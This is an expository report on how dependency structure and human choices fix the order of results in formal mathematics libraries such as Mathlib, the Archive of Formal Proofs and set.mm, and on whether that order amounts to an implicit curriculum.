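# The order of results in formal mathematics libraries as an implicit human curriculum

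## What order does a formal library put its results in?

A formal library is a collection of mathematical definitions and theorems whose proofs a computer has checked. Three well-known ones are Mathlib, written for the proof assistant Lean; the Archive of Formal Proofs, written for Isabelle; and set.mm, a database in the language Metamath. In all three, a result must come after everything its proof uses. A reader who starts at the beginning therefore never meets a theorem before the material that supports it, which is roughly what textbook writers and syllabus designers also try to arrange. This rule determines only part of the order, and people chose the rest, perhaps following the way they learned mathematics themselves, or perhaps for practical reasons such as keeping files short.

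AI safety researchers are interested in the order of results because some of them want to train theorem-proving systems only on formal material, hoping the systems will learn little about people. If the order of a library reflects how people think or learn, the material contains more information about people than is apparent from its symbols.

### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of definitions, statements and proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, a small component called the kernel does the checking. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checkers, says that for each new item the kernel confirms that the name is free, that the statement is well formed, and that the proof proves that exact statement. Most users never write a full proof by hand. They write tactics, which are short commands that make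 Lean construct the details. A bug in a tactic does no harm, because the kernel still checks the proof it produces, just as it checks a proof produced by a neural network. But a minimal checker gives no protection against a library that is logically sound but misleads its human readers, for instance because someone has redefined a notion deep in the foundations where no referee will look.

Checking proofs would be worthless if a proof could depend on the theorem it proves. Suppose the proof of theorem A cites B, and the proof of B cites A. Each proof looks fine alone, but together they establish nothing, and the same circular reasoning could prove that 0 = 1. Proof assistants prevent this by letting each item refer only to items that have already been checked. *Metamath* (Megill and Wheeler, 2019) describes this rule as part of the Metamath language, where every label in a proof must name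 either one of the theorem's own hypotheses or an earlier assertion. Lean lets a programmer define a number y as y only if the definition is marked "unsafe", and proofs can't use anything with that mark.

### Declarations, premises and the graph they form

Each named item in a library is a declaration, which may be a definition, a theorem, an axiom, or an instance. An instance is Lean's way of recording a fact such as "the integers form a ring" so that the system can look it up. The earlier declarations that a proof uses are its premises. The dependency graph has a dot for every declaration and an arrow from each declaration to every other one it uses. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, extracted this graph for Mathlib as of February 2026 and counted 308,129 declarations and about 8.4 million arrows.

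Many of those arrows don't correspond to anything a person typed. Lean's proof that no natural number is smaller than itself names one earlier theorem, which rules out n + 1 ≤ n. Li and colleagues show three arrows leaving the proof. Lean supplied the other two, one to the item that "<" stands for and one to the item that defines "<" for the natural numbers.

An arrow can also come from a theorem's statement or only from its proof. *KnowTeX* (Uskuplu, Moss and de Paiva, 2026), a paper about a tool that draws dependency graphs for ordinary mathematical texts, gives an example with the definition of a ring, a lemma that if 1 = 0 in a ring then every element is zero, and a corollary that such a ring has only one element. Stating the corollary requires the definition of a ring. The lemma is used only in the proof, and a different proof might not need it.

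Each declaration uses only earlier ones, so following the arrows always leads backwards through the library and never returns to the starting point. A graph with this property is called a directed acyclic graph. Conversely, the declarations in any finite graph without loops can be listed so that each comes after everything it depends on. Some declaration must use no others, because otherwise one could follow arrows forever, and in a finite graph that would mean revisiting a declaration, which would be a loop. To build the list, we put such a declaration first, delete it from the graph, and repeat with what is left to find the next one.

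Such a list is a topological order, also called a linear extension. If pos(a) is the place of declaration a in the list, then pos(b) < pos(a) whenever a uses b. The procedure often allows any of several declarations to come next, so one graph usually has many topological orders.

The depth of the graph is the number of arrows in its longest chain of dependencies. A declaration that uses no others has depth 0, and any other declaration has a depth one more than the greatest depth among the declarations it uses.

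Mathlib has one technical exception to acyclicity. Li and colleagues found 4,713 pairs of declarations that point at each other. Each pair consists of a type and one of its constructors, such as the natural numbers and the successor function that generates them, and neither makes sense without the other. Merging each type with its constructors into one dot removes the loops.

A prover is a program, today often a trained neural network, that searches for formal proofs. The library gives it a very large store of possible premises. The declarations that a theorem may use, called its accessible premises, are those that come earlier in its own file or are in files that its file imports. Hardly any of them will help with a given goal. Li and colleagues found that Mathlib's developers use a median of 1.6% of what they import. Premise selection is the task of ranking the library's declarations by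 how useful they are likely to be for the goal.

### A library of six items

A toy library makes all this concrete. It contains two ways of making natural numbers, a definition of addition, and three theorems.

| Declaration | Content | Uses | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero | the number 0 | nothing | 0 |
| succ | the successor function, which takes n to the next number | nothing | 0 |
| add | n + 0 = n, and n + succ m = succ (n + m) | zero, succ | 1 |
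| zero_add | 0 + n = n | add | 2 |
| succ_add | succ n + m = succ (n + m) | add | 2 |
| add_comm | n + m = m + n | zero_add, succ_add | 3 |

The definition of addition can mention addition without creating the forbidden circle because the number on the right shrinks at every step until it reaches zero. Lean translates a definition of this kind into an application of a general recursion principle for the natural numbers, so the finished item has no arrow to itself.

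This definition gives n + 0 = n directly, but 0 + n = n needs a proof by induction. For n = 0, the definition gives 0 + 0 = 0. If 0 + n = n holds for some n, then 0 + succ n = succ (0 + n) = succ n, so it also holds for the next number. The proof of succ_add is similar, by induction on m. The proof of commutativity uses both results and is also by induction on m. For m = 0, the claim is n + 0 = 0 + n, which follows from zero_add. For the step, suppose n + m = m + n. Then n + succ m = succ (n + m) = succ (m + n) = succ m + n, where the last equality is succ_add.

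The arrows run from add_comm to zero_add and succ_add, from each of these to add, and from add to zero and succ. The theorem zero_add also mentions zero directly, but the table omits that arrow and others like it because the path through add already puts zero earlier. Uskuplu and colleagues also omit such arrows from their drawings. The longest chain, from add_comm through zero_add and add to zero, has three arrows, so the library has depth 3.

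Here are two valid orders:

- zero, succ, add, zero_add, succ_add, add_comm
- succ, zero, add, succ_add, zero_add, add_comm

Two more orders are possible, each differing from the first list by one swap. In all four, add is third and add_comm is last. A file that placed add_comm before succ_add would fail the check, because the proof of add_comm would cite succ_add before it was defined. But the file's author must still choose one of the four orders, and logic does not determine which.

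### Three ways to store the order

Lean spreads a library over many source files. This report calls each source file a module. At the top of a module stand import statements, and according to the Lean Language Reference's *Source Files and Modules*, these name the modules that Lean must process beforehand. Below the imports comes a sequence of commands, which Lean works through from top to bottom. The import graph has a dot for each module and an arrow for each import statement; Mathlib's has 7,563 dots. In an ordinary source file imports carry over, so that a file which imports B also receives whatever B imports. (Recent versions of Lean reserve the word "module" for files that separate public from private content, and there an import carries over only if its author marks it as public.)

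Mathlib thus fixes a full order within each file but only a partial order between files. For example, the toy library could be split into four files: one for zero, succ and add, one for zero_add, one for succ_add, and one that imports the previous two and proves add_comm. Nothing in these files would show whether zero_add comes before succ_add.

Isabelle also organizes results into files, called theories, and each theory opens with a list of the theories it imports. Related theories form a session. In practice every session builds on a parent session, and the sessions form their own graph, as Isabelle's system manual explains. The Archive of Formal Proofs resembles a journal to which authors submit entries. Each entry is a self-contained development with its own theories and session files, and it may build on earlier entries. Luan (2024) pointed out on the Isabelle mailing list that some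 theory files in the Archive are not listed in any session or imported by any other theory. Fabian Huch confirmed that the build never checks such files, so they are not part of the Archive's order even though they are in its folders.

Metamath has the plainest format. A database is one sequence of statements, and although an author may spread it over several files, the software joins them before checking anything. The database set.mm is one long file that starts from the axioms of logic and set theory. In 2019 it held 32,250 proved statements and 2,254 accepted without proof, according to Megill and Wheeler. The file follows one of the enormous number of topological orders that its dependency graph permits, so it records many more decisions about sequence than logic required.

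### What "implicit curriculum" can mean

Some newcomers try to use a library's order as a reading plan. On the Lean community's forum, Mascellani (2023, *Mathlib modules in topological sort*) asked for a list of Mathlib's modules in topological order because he found the library daunting and wanted to know what to look at first. When Eric Wieser asked whether he wanted any topological order or the one in which Lean actually imports the files, Mascellani said any would do. Wieser doubted the list would be much use, since similar files can be arbitrarily far apart in it. Mascellani agreed that this was a problem but still found the list better for an overview.

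An implicit curriculum is a sequence of material that a learner receives through the arrangement of its data, without anyone having set it as a syllabus. Someone who says that a formal library has an implicit curriculum could be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

Only a comparison with actual curricula and textbooks can show whether the order of results in Mathlib or set.mm resembles the order in which schools and universities teach them. Uskuplu and colleagues come close to equating library order with learning order when they recommend dependency graphs for planning a course of study. A student who wants to reach the Yoneda Lemma, a central theorem of category theory, can trace the graph back and read only the results the lemma depends on. The paper covers a single textbook and reports no trial with students. Even if the advice is good, it shows only that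 a graph can give a learner a workable path.

A weaker claim is that the order reflects human choices of some kind, whether or not they have anything to do with teaching. For example, IsarMathLib, another library for Isabelle, contains a theory file called *More on logic and sets in Metamatah*. A comment in it explains that it exists only to keep the basic theorems from filling one huge file, so the boundary between it and its predecessor reflects a preference for shorter files. Lean users also have a command, described on Reservoir's *importGraph* page, that suggests files higher up in the import hierarchy to which a declaration could move. The command would have no purpose if each declaration could logically go in only one file. Li and colleagues go further and attribute Mathlib's large-scale organisation to human habits of thought and ways of working together, though they concede that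 they infer this from the finished library and did not follow contributors at work. Measuring how much people chose requires comparing the actual order with the other orders that the same dependencies allow.

A prover trained on a library does not necessarily learn the library's order, even if people chose that order to suit learners or for some other reason. A training program may shuffle the theorems, present them by difficulty, or keep the order of the files. Li and colleagues observe that current datasets typically present each theorem as an isolated item, with its statement and proof but without its surroundings. Such datasets omit the order of the files but include the premises that each proof cites, and those citations are the arrows of the dependency graph.

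## How much of the order does logic force, and how much do people choose?

The toy library's definitions and proofs allowed four orders. Different definitions and proofs would have produced different arrows, and so a different set of permitted orders. People therefore influence a library's order both when they write its definitions and proofs and when they arrange its results in a sequence. The freedom that remains once the arrows are fixed is easier to measure.

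### Counting the permitted orders

Let P be the set of results in a library, together with their dependencies. A linear extension of P is an ordering of all the results in which each one comes after everything it depends on, and e(P) is the number of such orderings. Its logarithm, log₂ e(P), measures how much freedom logic leaves in the order. It is the number of bits (answers to yes-or-no questions) needed to pick out one of these orderings for someone who already knows all the dependencies.

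For the toy library, e(P) is 4, so 2 bits are free. Without dependencies, its six items could be arranged in 6! = 720 orders, which is about 9.5 bits. The dependencies therefore determine about 7.5 of those 9.5 bits.

If every result in a library used the one before it, only one order would work, and people would have 0 bits of choice. If none of the n results used any other, all n! orders would work, and people would have log₂ n! bits of choice. For example, ten unrelated lemmas can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, which is about 21.8 bits.

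Nobody knows a fast way to compute e(P) exactly for every large graph, but depth gives an easy lower bound. Every arrow leads to an item of smaller depth, so two items of equal depth can't depend on each other, even indirectly. One can therefore list everything of depth 0, then everything of depth 1, and so on, shuffling each level at will. If the levels contain n₀, n₁, …, n_d items, then

e(P) ≥ n₀! × n₁! × … × n_d!

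In the toy library this gives 2! × 1! × 2! × 1! = 4, which happens to be exact. Usually the bound is too low, because it counts only lists that finish one level before starting the next. Suppose b uses a, and d uses c, with no other arrows. The levels are {a, c} and {b, d}, so the bound is 4, but six lists are valid. The bound misses a, b, c, d and c, d, a, b, which finish one topic before starting the other, as most textbooks do.

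### The bound for Mathlib

Li and colleagues report 7,563 modules in Mathlib's import graph and a depth of 153, which makes 154 levels because depth starts at 0. The bound doesn't require the size of each level, since the product of factorials is smallest when the levels are as equal as possible. (Moving one item from a level of a items to a level of b items multiplies the product by (b + 1)/a, which is less than 1 whenever a is greater than b + 1.) Dividing 7,563 modules as evenly as possible gives 137 levels of 49 and 17 levels of 50. Hence

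log₂ e(P) ≥ 137 × log₂ 49! + 17 × log₂ 50! ≈ 137 × 208.56 + 17 × 214.21 ≈ 32,200

A list of 7,563 files with no constraints would have log₂ 7,563! ≈ 86,500 free bits, so the imports leave open more than a third of the information in an ordering of Mathlib's files. Li and colleagues elsewhere give the longest chain as 161 modules, which would lower the bound only to about 31,750 bits.

The true number may be much higher. A depth of 153 means that some chain of 154 modules must appear in one fixed order. Only one in 154! arrangements has the chain in that order, which removes about 900 bits and leaves 85,600. Graphs with the same number of modules and depth exist at both ends of this range, so only a calculation on the whole import graph could narrow the range. The import graph also rules out some orders that logic would allow, because an import brings in a whole file even when the author needs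 only one lemma from it.

### Free bits that nobody has chosen

Mathlib has one file that imports every module, but a program generates it in alphabetical order. The developers don't publish a list in dependency order, so nobody has chosen those 32,000 bits. The bits need values only when someone turns the graph into a sequence. Schnabel (2025) did this on the Lean community's forum, with a script that built Mathlib's import graph and sorted it topologically, and he sorted the theorems of set.mm the same way. A sorting program needs a rule for breaking ties, such as alphabetical order or the order in which it read the files. The part of the order that dependencies leave free reflects that rule, and it may contain no information about how anybody thinks mathematics should proceed.

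Within a Mathlib file, however, the author does set the order. Ten unrelated lemmas can be arranged in 3.6 million ways, and the author may have chosen one carefully or just written the lemmas down as they came to mind. The count of free bits is the same in both cases, so it doesn't measure how deliberate the choice was.

People also decide the overall order of set.mm. Anarcocap-socdem (2020) asked on the Metamath mailing list, in *How can I find the dependencies at the Table of Contents level?*, whether the database grows like a tree, with logic and set theory as roots and numbers, algebra and topology as separate stems. Mario Carneiro replied that the maintainers make no serious attempt to keep such branches apart, and that any later section may refer to any earlier one. He added that references between sections are less common simply because the subjects differ. The order of the table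 of contents therefore doesn't show that a section needs the sections before it.

Ordinary papers allow even more freedom in the order of results. Park (2026) points out in *Dependency Graphs of Mathematical Arguments* that a calculation in an appendix may support a theorem in the main text. A proof assistant would reject that order, so formalizing the paper means putting the calculation before the theorem.

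### Other proofs and definitions give other arrows

Park notes that different proofs of the same theorem may use different premises. If a theorem has two proofs, a reader needs all the premises of one or the other, but a library normally stores only one proof and its premises. Li and colleagues report that 43.9% of the arrows in Mathlib come only from proofs. New proofs could change those arrows without changing any definition or theorem statement.

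Recorded dependencies can also include things that a proof doesn't need. *mizar-items* (2011), a paper about the library of the proof assistant Mizar, starts with more material than an item needs to pass the checker and cuts it down towards a minimal set. Removing each unnecessary dependency may allow the results to be arranged in more orders.

The choice of definitions affects the order of results as much as the choice of proofs does. The toy library defined addition by recursion on the number on the right. Its author could have defined the same function by recursion on the number on the left, with 0 + m = m and succ n + m = succ (n + m). Then zero_add and succ_add would hold by definition, but n + 0 = n and n + succ m = succ (n + m), which were true by definition before, would need proofs by induction. The proof of commutativity would use these two theorems instead of zero_add and succ_add.

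Choosing different foundations for a whole subject has much larger effects. According to Stephen Wolfram's online chapter *Empirical Metamathematics*, Euclid's proof of the Pythagorean theorem rests on ten axioms and 28 intermediate theorems. The set.mm proof rests on 6,970 intermediate theorems, about 18% of the database, and on 48 of its 49 basic axioms, 25 of which concern numbers. Euclid could prove the theorem early because he started from points and lines, whereas in set.mm it can come only after the real and complex numbers.

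### Three ways to get the real numbers

The rational numbers have gaps. For example, no fraction squared equals 2. The real numbers fill these gaps, and mathematicians have several standard ways to introduce them.

One can build the real numbers from Cauchy sequences, which are sequences of rationals, such as 1, 1.4, 1.41, 1.414, …, whose terms eventually lie as close together as one likes. More exactly, for every rational ε > 0 there must be an N such that |aₘ − aₙ| < ε whenever m and n are at least N. Two Cauchy sequences represent the same real number if their difference tends to 0. This definition uses sequences, absolute values and limits, all for rational numbers.

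Dedekind cuts require no sequences, only sets and the arithmetic and order of the rationals. A cut is a set of rationals that has no largest member and contains every rational below any of its members. It must not be empty or contain all the rationals. For example, the square root of 2 is the set of all rationals q with q < 0 or q² < 2.

Calculus depends on two theorems about the real numbers, and the construction an author picks usually determines which is proved first. One says that every Cauchy sequence of real numbers has a limit. The other says that every nonempty set of real numbers with an upper bound has a least upper bound. With Dedekind cuts, the second theorem comes almost immediately, because the union of the cuts in the set is the least upper bound. The usual proof that Cauchy sequences have limits then relies on least upper bounds. Authors who start from Cauchy sequences normally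 prove the theorem about limits first. They then find a least upper bound by repeatedly halving an interval, which produces a Cauchy sequence that converges to it.

A third approach skips the construction and assumes as axioms that the real numbers can be added, multiplied and ordered in the usual way and have least upper bounds. An author can then define the rationals as the quotients of integers inside the real numbers, without constructing them separately. This reverses another dependency, because the rationals are now defined from the reals.

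| Approach | Rationals and reals | Limits and least upper bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Cauchy sequences | the reals use the rationals | the theorem on least upper bounds uses the theorem on limits |
| Dedekind cuts | the reals use the rationals | the theorem on limits uses the theorem on least upper bounds |
| Axioms | the rationals use the reals | the theorem on limits uses the axiom on least upper bounds |

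A choice of this sort has moved material in set.mm. Thierry Arnoux, also replying to Anarcocap-socdem, explained that the database has an "early definition" of the complex numbers as a structure with both algebraic and topological properties. The maintainers therefore have to put some definitions from topology earlier than they would otherwise need to.

### Two definitions of the derivative

The derivative of a function f at a point a, as students first meet it, is the limit

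f′(a) = lim (f(a + h) − f(a)) / h as h → 0

The definition uses real numbers, division and limits. A more general notion, the Fréchet derivative, also covers functions of several variables and functions between infinite-dimensional spaces. Here a and h belong to a normed space, which is a space of vectors that have lengths. One can't divide by a vector, so the derivative is instead a continuous linear map L that approximates the change in f so well that

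‖f(a + h) − f(a) − L(h)‖ / ‖h‖ → 0 as h → 0

On the real line, every linear map is multiplication by some number c, so L(h) = ch. The fraction then becomes |(f(a + h) − f(a))/h − c|, which tends to 0 exactly when the difference quotient tends to c. An author can therefore define the ordinary derivative as L(1), the Fréchet derivative evaluated at 1.

The definitions people choose for a library can determine which orders the proof assistant allows. If a library defines the ordinary derivative and the Fréchet derivative separately, either can come first. If it defines the ordinary derivative as L(1), where L is the Fréchet derivative at a point, then normed spaces and continuous linear maps must come before the derivative that students meet at school.

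Library authors have a good reason to put general results first, because they can prove the chain rule once for Fréchet derivatives and obtain the one-variable rule as a special case. A textbook author whose readers have never seen a normed space has an equally good reason to avoid that order.

### Every permitted order is a possible curriculum

The general definition might still suit learners, if any order that respects prerequisites is good enough. *A Mathematical Theory of Understanding* (Taşkesen, 2026) defines such an order precisely. In its model, a learner (a person or a machine) starts with some concepts and has fixed rules of the form "whoever has these concepts can acquire that one". A valid ordered curriculum is a sequence of such steps in which the learner already has the prerequisites for each step. The paper proves that every concept the learner can ever reach has such a curriculum.

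The proof that a concept is reachable is a derivation tree. The target concept is the root, each concept's prerequisites are its children, and the starting concepts are the leaves. Any topological order of this tree that puts prerequisites first is a valid curriculum, because the learner reaches each concept only after seeing everything it needs.

If the prerequisites for understanding a theorem are the premises of its proof, then every topological order of a library is a valid curriculum, even one that jumps between group theory and measure theory at every step. This result gives no reason to prefer a more sensible order. Taşkesen deliberately leaves forgetting and analogy out of the model, and these are among the reasons a person would struggle with the jumps.

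The premises of a proof may not be the prerequisites for understanding it. Taşkesen describes two learners who both start with counting and end with multiplication. One needs to understand addition before rectangular arrays of objects, and the other needs to understand the arrays first. Both learn the same four concepts, but no single order works for both. A dependency graph has one set of arrows, so it can match at most one of these learners. Park likewise warns that the order of logical dependency need not be the best order for teaching.

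The model also assumes that a student learns nothing from a lesson that comes too early. Taşkesen acknowledges that a student might copy down a formula and understand it later, and that allowing for this could make teaching faster. A valid order matters less for such a student.

### Euclid's order

Euclid used this freedom when he arranged the 465 theorems in the thirteen books of his *Elements* around 300 BC. The work served as a textbook for over two thousand years. *The Empirical Metamathematics of Euclid and Beyond* (Wolfram, 2020) turns the references in the standard proofs into a dependency graph. Every proof cites only axioms and earlier theorems, so the printed order is a topological order of this graph.

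A working notebook on Wolfram Cloud sorts the theorems into 32 levels. It doesn't define the levels, but they agree with the longest chains of references it prints. Theorems on level 1 cite only axioms. Counting through the books gives each theorem's printed position.

| Theorem | Printed position | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1, constructing an equilateral triangle | 1 | 1 |
| 1.47, the Pythagorean theorem | 47 | 19 |
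| 9.20, there are infinitely many primes | 259 | 2 |
| 11.1, a straight line can't lie partly in a plane and partly above it | 391 | 1 |
| 13.18, comparing the sides of the five regular solids | 465 | 32 |

The two orders agree at the beginning and the end but differ greatly in between. Euclid could have put the theorem about primes on one of his first pages, because it needs little more than the fact that every composite number has a prime factor. He put it more than two hundred theorems after the Pythagorean theorem, which depends on a far longer chain of earlier theorems. He was evidently grouping theorems by subject. Books 1 to 6 cover plane geometry. Books 7 to 9 cover whole numbers and, as Wolfram notes, refer little to the other books. A list arranged by level would start with 27 theorems from seven different books.

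Multiplying the factorials of the level sizes also gives a minimum number of possible orders, which shows that Euclid had at least 1,290 bits of choice. He would have had about 3,455 bits if none of the 465 theorems depended on another. A person made all of these choices, unlike in Mathlib's import graph.

The count takes the arrows as given, but the order may have helped to produce them. Wolfram thinks the original *Elements* stated its theorems without proofs and that later writers supplied the proofs now standard. If he is right, those writers could cite only what Euclid had placed earlier, even where a later theorem would have given a shorter proof.

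## What decides the order in Mathlib, the Archive of Formal Proofs and set.mm?

The three formal libraries order their results differently. Each has many authors, whose work a computer must check, whereas Euclid could arrange his theorems to suit a single plan. Mathlib's contributors want general results that they can reuse and a library that Lean can check quickly. Authors submit separate pieces of work to the Archive of Formal Proofs whenever they finish them. The maintainers of set.mm build every object from the axioms of logic and set theory, and a reader who starts at the beginning reaches 2 + 2 = 4 only after more than 12,000 other statements.

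### Arrows that nobody typed

For their February 2026 version of Mathlib, Li and colleagues used the tool importGraph to get the import statements, jixia to get the arrows between declarations, and lean-training-data to get further details of each declaration.

Lean adds arrows for notation, as it did for "<" in the proof that no natural number is smaller than itself. Such additions make up 74.2% of all arrows between declarations. The most cited declaration in Mathlib is therefore OfNat.ofNat, with 89,936 incoming arrows. It turns a numeral such as 0 or 7 into a number of the required kind. The fact that everything equals itself comes second, with 69,580 arrows. The Chinese remainder theorem, a classical result about remainders, isn't in the top 100.

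People chose these arrows only indirectly, by designing Lean's notation and Mathlib's instances. Another proof assistant would record different arrows for the same mathematics. Some of the added arrows have mathematical content, such as those to the fact that the integers form a ring, which a textbook author would omit because readers already know it. Others only show why notation and equality must come first in the library.

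The people who wrote individual proofs had more influence on the 43.9% of arrows that come only from proofs. Another 8.1% come only from statements, and 48.0% come from both. Li and colleagues compare the first two figures and conclude that proving shapes the graph more than the content of the statements does, but their comparison leaves out the arrows that come from both. Altogether, 56.1% of the arrows appear in statements, and no new proof could remove them.

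*Technical Report*, an unsigned online re-analysis, used a different extraction tool on a later version of Mathlib and nine other projects. It gives 33% for statements only, 41% for proofs only and 26% for both. The two studies divide the arrows in statements differently, but in both, a little over two fifths of all arrows depend purely on someone's choice of proof.

Many theorems put no constraint on what follows them. Li and colleagues found that no other declaration cites 109,088 of Mathlib's 243,725 theorems, or 44.8%. Such a theorem has to come after its own premises, but its author could otherwise put it anywhere, even on the last page. The same holds for 1,433 whole files that no other Mathlib file imports. (Treating these files as one level raises the lower bound on Mathlib's free bits from about 32,200 to about 37,400.)

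### Names and subjects

Mathlib's contributors also group declarations by name. For example, the theorem Nat.Prime.dvd_mul belongs to the namespace Nat.Prime, which is inside Nat, the namespace for natural numbers. Lean doesn't require names to match files or dependencies, so the namespaces show how people choose to classify mathematics.

According to Li and colleagues, 50.9% of the arrows between declarations lead from one namespace to another. The true share may be higher, because they had no file information for 29.9% of the arrows and counted those separately. Among the arrows with file information, about 73% lead to another namespace. *Technical Report* gives 78%, though it counts more kinds of arrow. A reader who followed the arrows back from a theorem would keep changing subject.

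No one could write the library by finishing one namespace before starting the next. A theorem about prime numbers in the namespace for natural numbers uses a theorem about the integers, and a theorem about least common multiples in the namespace for integers uses the definition of least common multiples for natural numbers. The theorems themselves can be put in a valid order, but neither namespace can come entirely before the other. Li and colleagues shortened every name to its first two parts and looked for groups of namespaces that all depend on one another in this way. The largest group contains 5,899 namespaces, 58% of the total. A book with one chapter for each of these namespaces would have to refer to later chapters, regardless of the chapter order.

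To find out how well the namespaces fit the dependencies, Li and colleagues sorted the declarations into communities with the Louvain algorithm and compared these with the namespaces. Louvain starts with every declaration in its own group, then repeatedly moves declarations between groups and merges groups, so that more dependencies stay inside groups than chance would produce.

Their measure of agreement uses entropy. If a division A splits a collection into groups that contain fractions p₁, p₂, … of the items, its entropy is

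H(A) = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

This is the uncertainty, in bits, about which group a randomly chosen item belongs to. The mutual information I(A; B) is the amount by which this uncertainty falls once one knows the item's group in another division B. The normalized mutual information, or NMI, is

NMI(A, B) = 2 I(A; B) / (H(A) + H(B))

Normalized mutual information (NMI) is 1 for identical divisions and 0 for independent ones. Suppose that grouping four lemmas by name gives {a, b} and {c, d}, while grouping them by dependency gives {a, b, c} and {d}. The entropies are 1 and about 0.81 bits, and the mutual information is about 0.31 bits. The NMI is then 0.62 / 1.81, or about 0.34, although the divisions differ only in where they place c.

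Mathlib's value also happens to be 0.34. The NMI between namespaces and file layout is much higher, at 0.71. Contributors therefore classify declarations in much the same way when naming them as when choosing files for them, but the dependencies follow this classification only loosely.

The NMI of 0.34 doesn't measure how many declarations are in the "wrong" namespace, because NMI also falls when one division is finer than the other. If each of the four lemmas had its own namespace and the dependencies grouped them into two pairs, nothing would conflict, but the NMI would be only 2/3. Mathlib has 3,184 top-level namespaces, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the Louvain algorithm can merge small communities into large ones, so some of the mismatch may come from the method.

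Files on the same subject do cluster in the import graph. When Li and colleagues applied the algorithm to files instead of declarations, one community of 1,398 files included 893 on category theory. Another consisted mainly of files on measure theory, probability and analysis. The NMI between communities of files and top-level directories was 0.42. People put related files in the same directory, and those files tend to import one another.

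### Why the chain of files is longer than the chain of results

Mathlib's longest chain of imports has 153 arrows, but its longest chain of declarations has only 84. The import chain can be longer because an import brings in a whole file. Suppose file A imports file B for one lemma, and file B imports file C for a different lemma. The files form a chain of two arrows, but the lemma that A needs may not depend on anything in C. A file must also import every tactic that its proofs run, even though the finished proofs usually don't refer to the tactic.

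The longest import chain starts at a file about prime numbers in arithmetic progressions (sequences with a constant step, such as 3, 7, 11, 15, …) and leads back through measure theory, topology, order theory and logic to a file called Tactic.Linter.DirectoryDependency. This is the only file in Mathlib that imports no other Mathlib file, so it comes first in every topological order of the library. It contains no mathematics, but a linter, which is a program that checks code for unwanted patterns. This linter helps control the order of the other files by warning contributors about unintended dependencies between different areas of Mathlib, as Baanen, Ballard and colleagues (2025) explain in *Growing Mathlib*.

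Li and colleagues give two explanations for the depth of the import graph that are hard to reconcile. They first attribute it to how people organize files. Elsewhere they note that the depth stays the same after they delete every redundant import, meaning any import of a file that other imports already bring in, and they take this as a sign of logical necessity. But deleting redundant imports can never shorten the longest chain. If an import on that chain were redundant, replacing it with a detour through another file would give a longer chain, which is impossible. The much smaller depth of the declaration graph is better evidence, and it favours the explanation based on file organization.

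The median import use of 1.6%, mentioned earlier, is based on the share of an imported file's declarations that the importing file uses. For example, a file about ordered structures in which 0 ≤ 1 imports a file with about 50 declarations and uses two of them, or 4%. An import therefore shows that one file has to precede another, but it is weak evidence that their subjects are closely related.

### The time it takes to check Mathlib

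Baanen and colleagues, who work on Mathlib, explain that imports affect how long the library takes to check. In August 2025 it had 1.9 million lines of code, and Lean could check a file only after checking everything the file imported. If every file took one minute, a single processor would need 7,563 minutes to check the version that Li and colleagues studied. With unlimited processors, Lean would still need 154 minutes, because the longest chain of imports has 154 files that must be checked in order.

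(The 161 modules that Li and colleagues give elsewhere form their "critical path", the chain that limits the speed of the build. The count may include files from outside Mathlib, since a depth of 153 allows no chain of more than 154 modules. Li and colleagues calculate the greatest possible speed-up as 7,563 divided by 161 and give the result as 22.4, but the quotient is about 47.)

Contributors can shorten the wait by splitting a file, so that others can import only the part they need. Li and colleagues say contributors routinely spread closely connected declarations over several files for this reason. Baanen and colleagues reproduce a list of proposed changes, one of which would split a basic file on analytic functions, adding 450 lines and removing 431. The change is labelled "tech debt", a programmer's term for untidy code that will cause extra work later. Such a split can change the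 library's import graph without changing any theorem or proof.

Mario Carneiro's tool shake looks for imports that a file doesn't use. With fewer imports, Lean has less to recheck after a change, and according to Baanen and colleagues, a tidy import structure also makes it easier to find the right place for a new result. The version of Mathlib that Li and colleagues studied had already gone through shake, but 4,122 of its 23,570 imports, or 17.5%, were still redundant. One file, Mathlib.Tactic, imports 315 others so that users can load many tactics with one line. Li and colleagues think that developers keep such imports for convenience.

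People also review the position of new material. Mathlib accepts a contribution only after a maintainer approves it, and under the review guidelines, reviewers check whether the code is in the right place. An automatic comment on each proposed change shows how it affects the imports of other files. Old decisions still affect the layout, however. Baanen and colleagues admit that some top-level directories are no longer coherent because of the library's age, and Li and colleagues describe a gradual move of the directory RingTheory into Algebra.

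In November 2025, Lean's developers introduced a module system with private imports, which don't carry over to other files. Lean must still process a privately imported file before the file that imports it. Baanen and colleagues, who wrote before the system was introduced, expected it to weaken the link between import structure and checking time, but warned that Mathlib would need a lot of deliberate redesign to benefit. Only about 4% of Mathlib's imports were private in February 2026.

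Li and colleagues acknowledge that a single version of Mathlib can show little about causes, and they had only a few summary figures from other versions. As a better test, they suggest comparing the dependency graph before and after the community moved Mathlib from Lean 3 to Lean 4, in effect a different language, between 2021 and 2023. The move changed the tools but kept the mathematics the same. If the graph also stayed the same, that would suggest that mathematics determines it, while a large change would point to the tools. Li and colleagues haven't yet made this comparison.

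### General results before special ones

Mathlib's contributors usually put general results first, for the reason given earlier in the example of the derivative. *The Lean Mathematical Library* (The mathlib Community, 2019) lists an extensive hierarchy of structures among the library's distinguishing features. The semigroup, near the bottom of this hierarchy, is a set with an associative multiplication, which means that (ab)c = a(bc). A monoid also has an element that behaves like the number 1, and a commutative monoid also satisfies ab = ba. Mathlib defines each structure as an extension of simpler ones, so a theorem about monoids automatically applies to the structures that extend them, such as groups, and to the multiplication of ordinary numbers.

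A fact about integers whose proof uses a theorem about all rings therefore has to come after the definition of a ring. The citation counts are consistent with this, since the definition of a category has 44,487 incoming citations and the real numbers have 26,637. But much of the difference may come from Mathlib's hundreds of files on category theory, which cite that definition.

A linter encourages contributors to generalize further by warning them when a proof never uses one of the theorem's assumptions. Deleting that assumption gives a stronger theorem with no extra work, so Baanen and colleagues call this a "free" generalization. The theorem may then be able to move earlier. For example, if somebody states a theorem for fields, where one can divide by any number except 0, but the proof never divides, the theorem could come before the definition of a field.

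Addition often comes after multiplication in Mathlib. The two operations obey many of the same laws, so a textbook author who has proved a theorem for one may write "similarly" for the other. Mathlib's contributors prove the multiplicative version, and a program called to_additive generates the additive one, whether or not anyone needs it. Li and colleagues count 18,659 such pairs. In the namespace AddEquiv, which deals with matching one additive structure to another, 119 of the 129 theorems are not cited by any other declaration.

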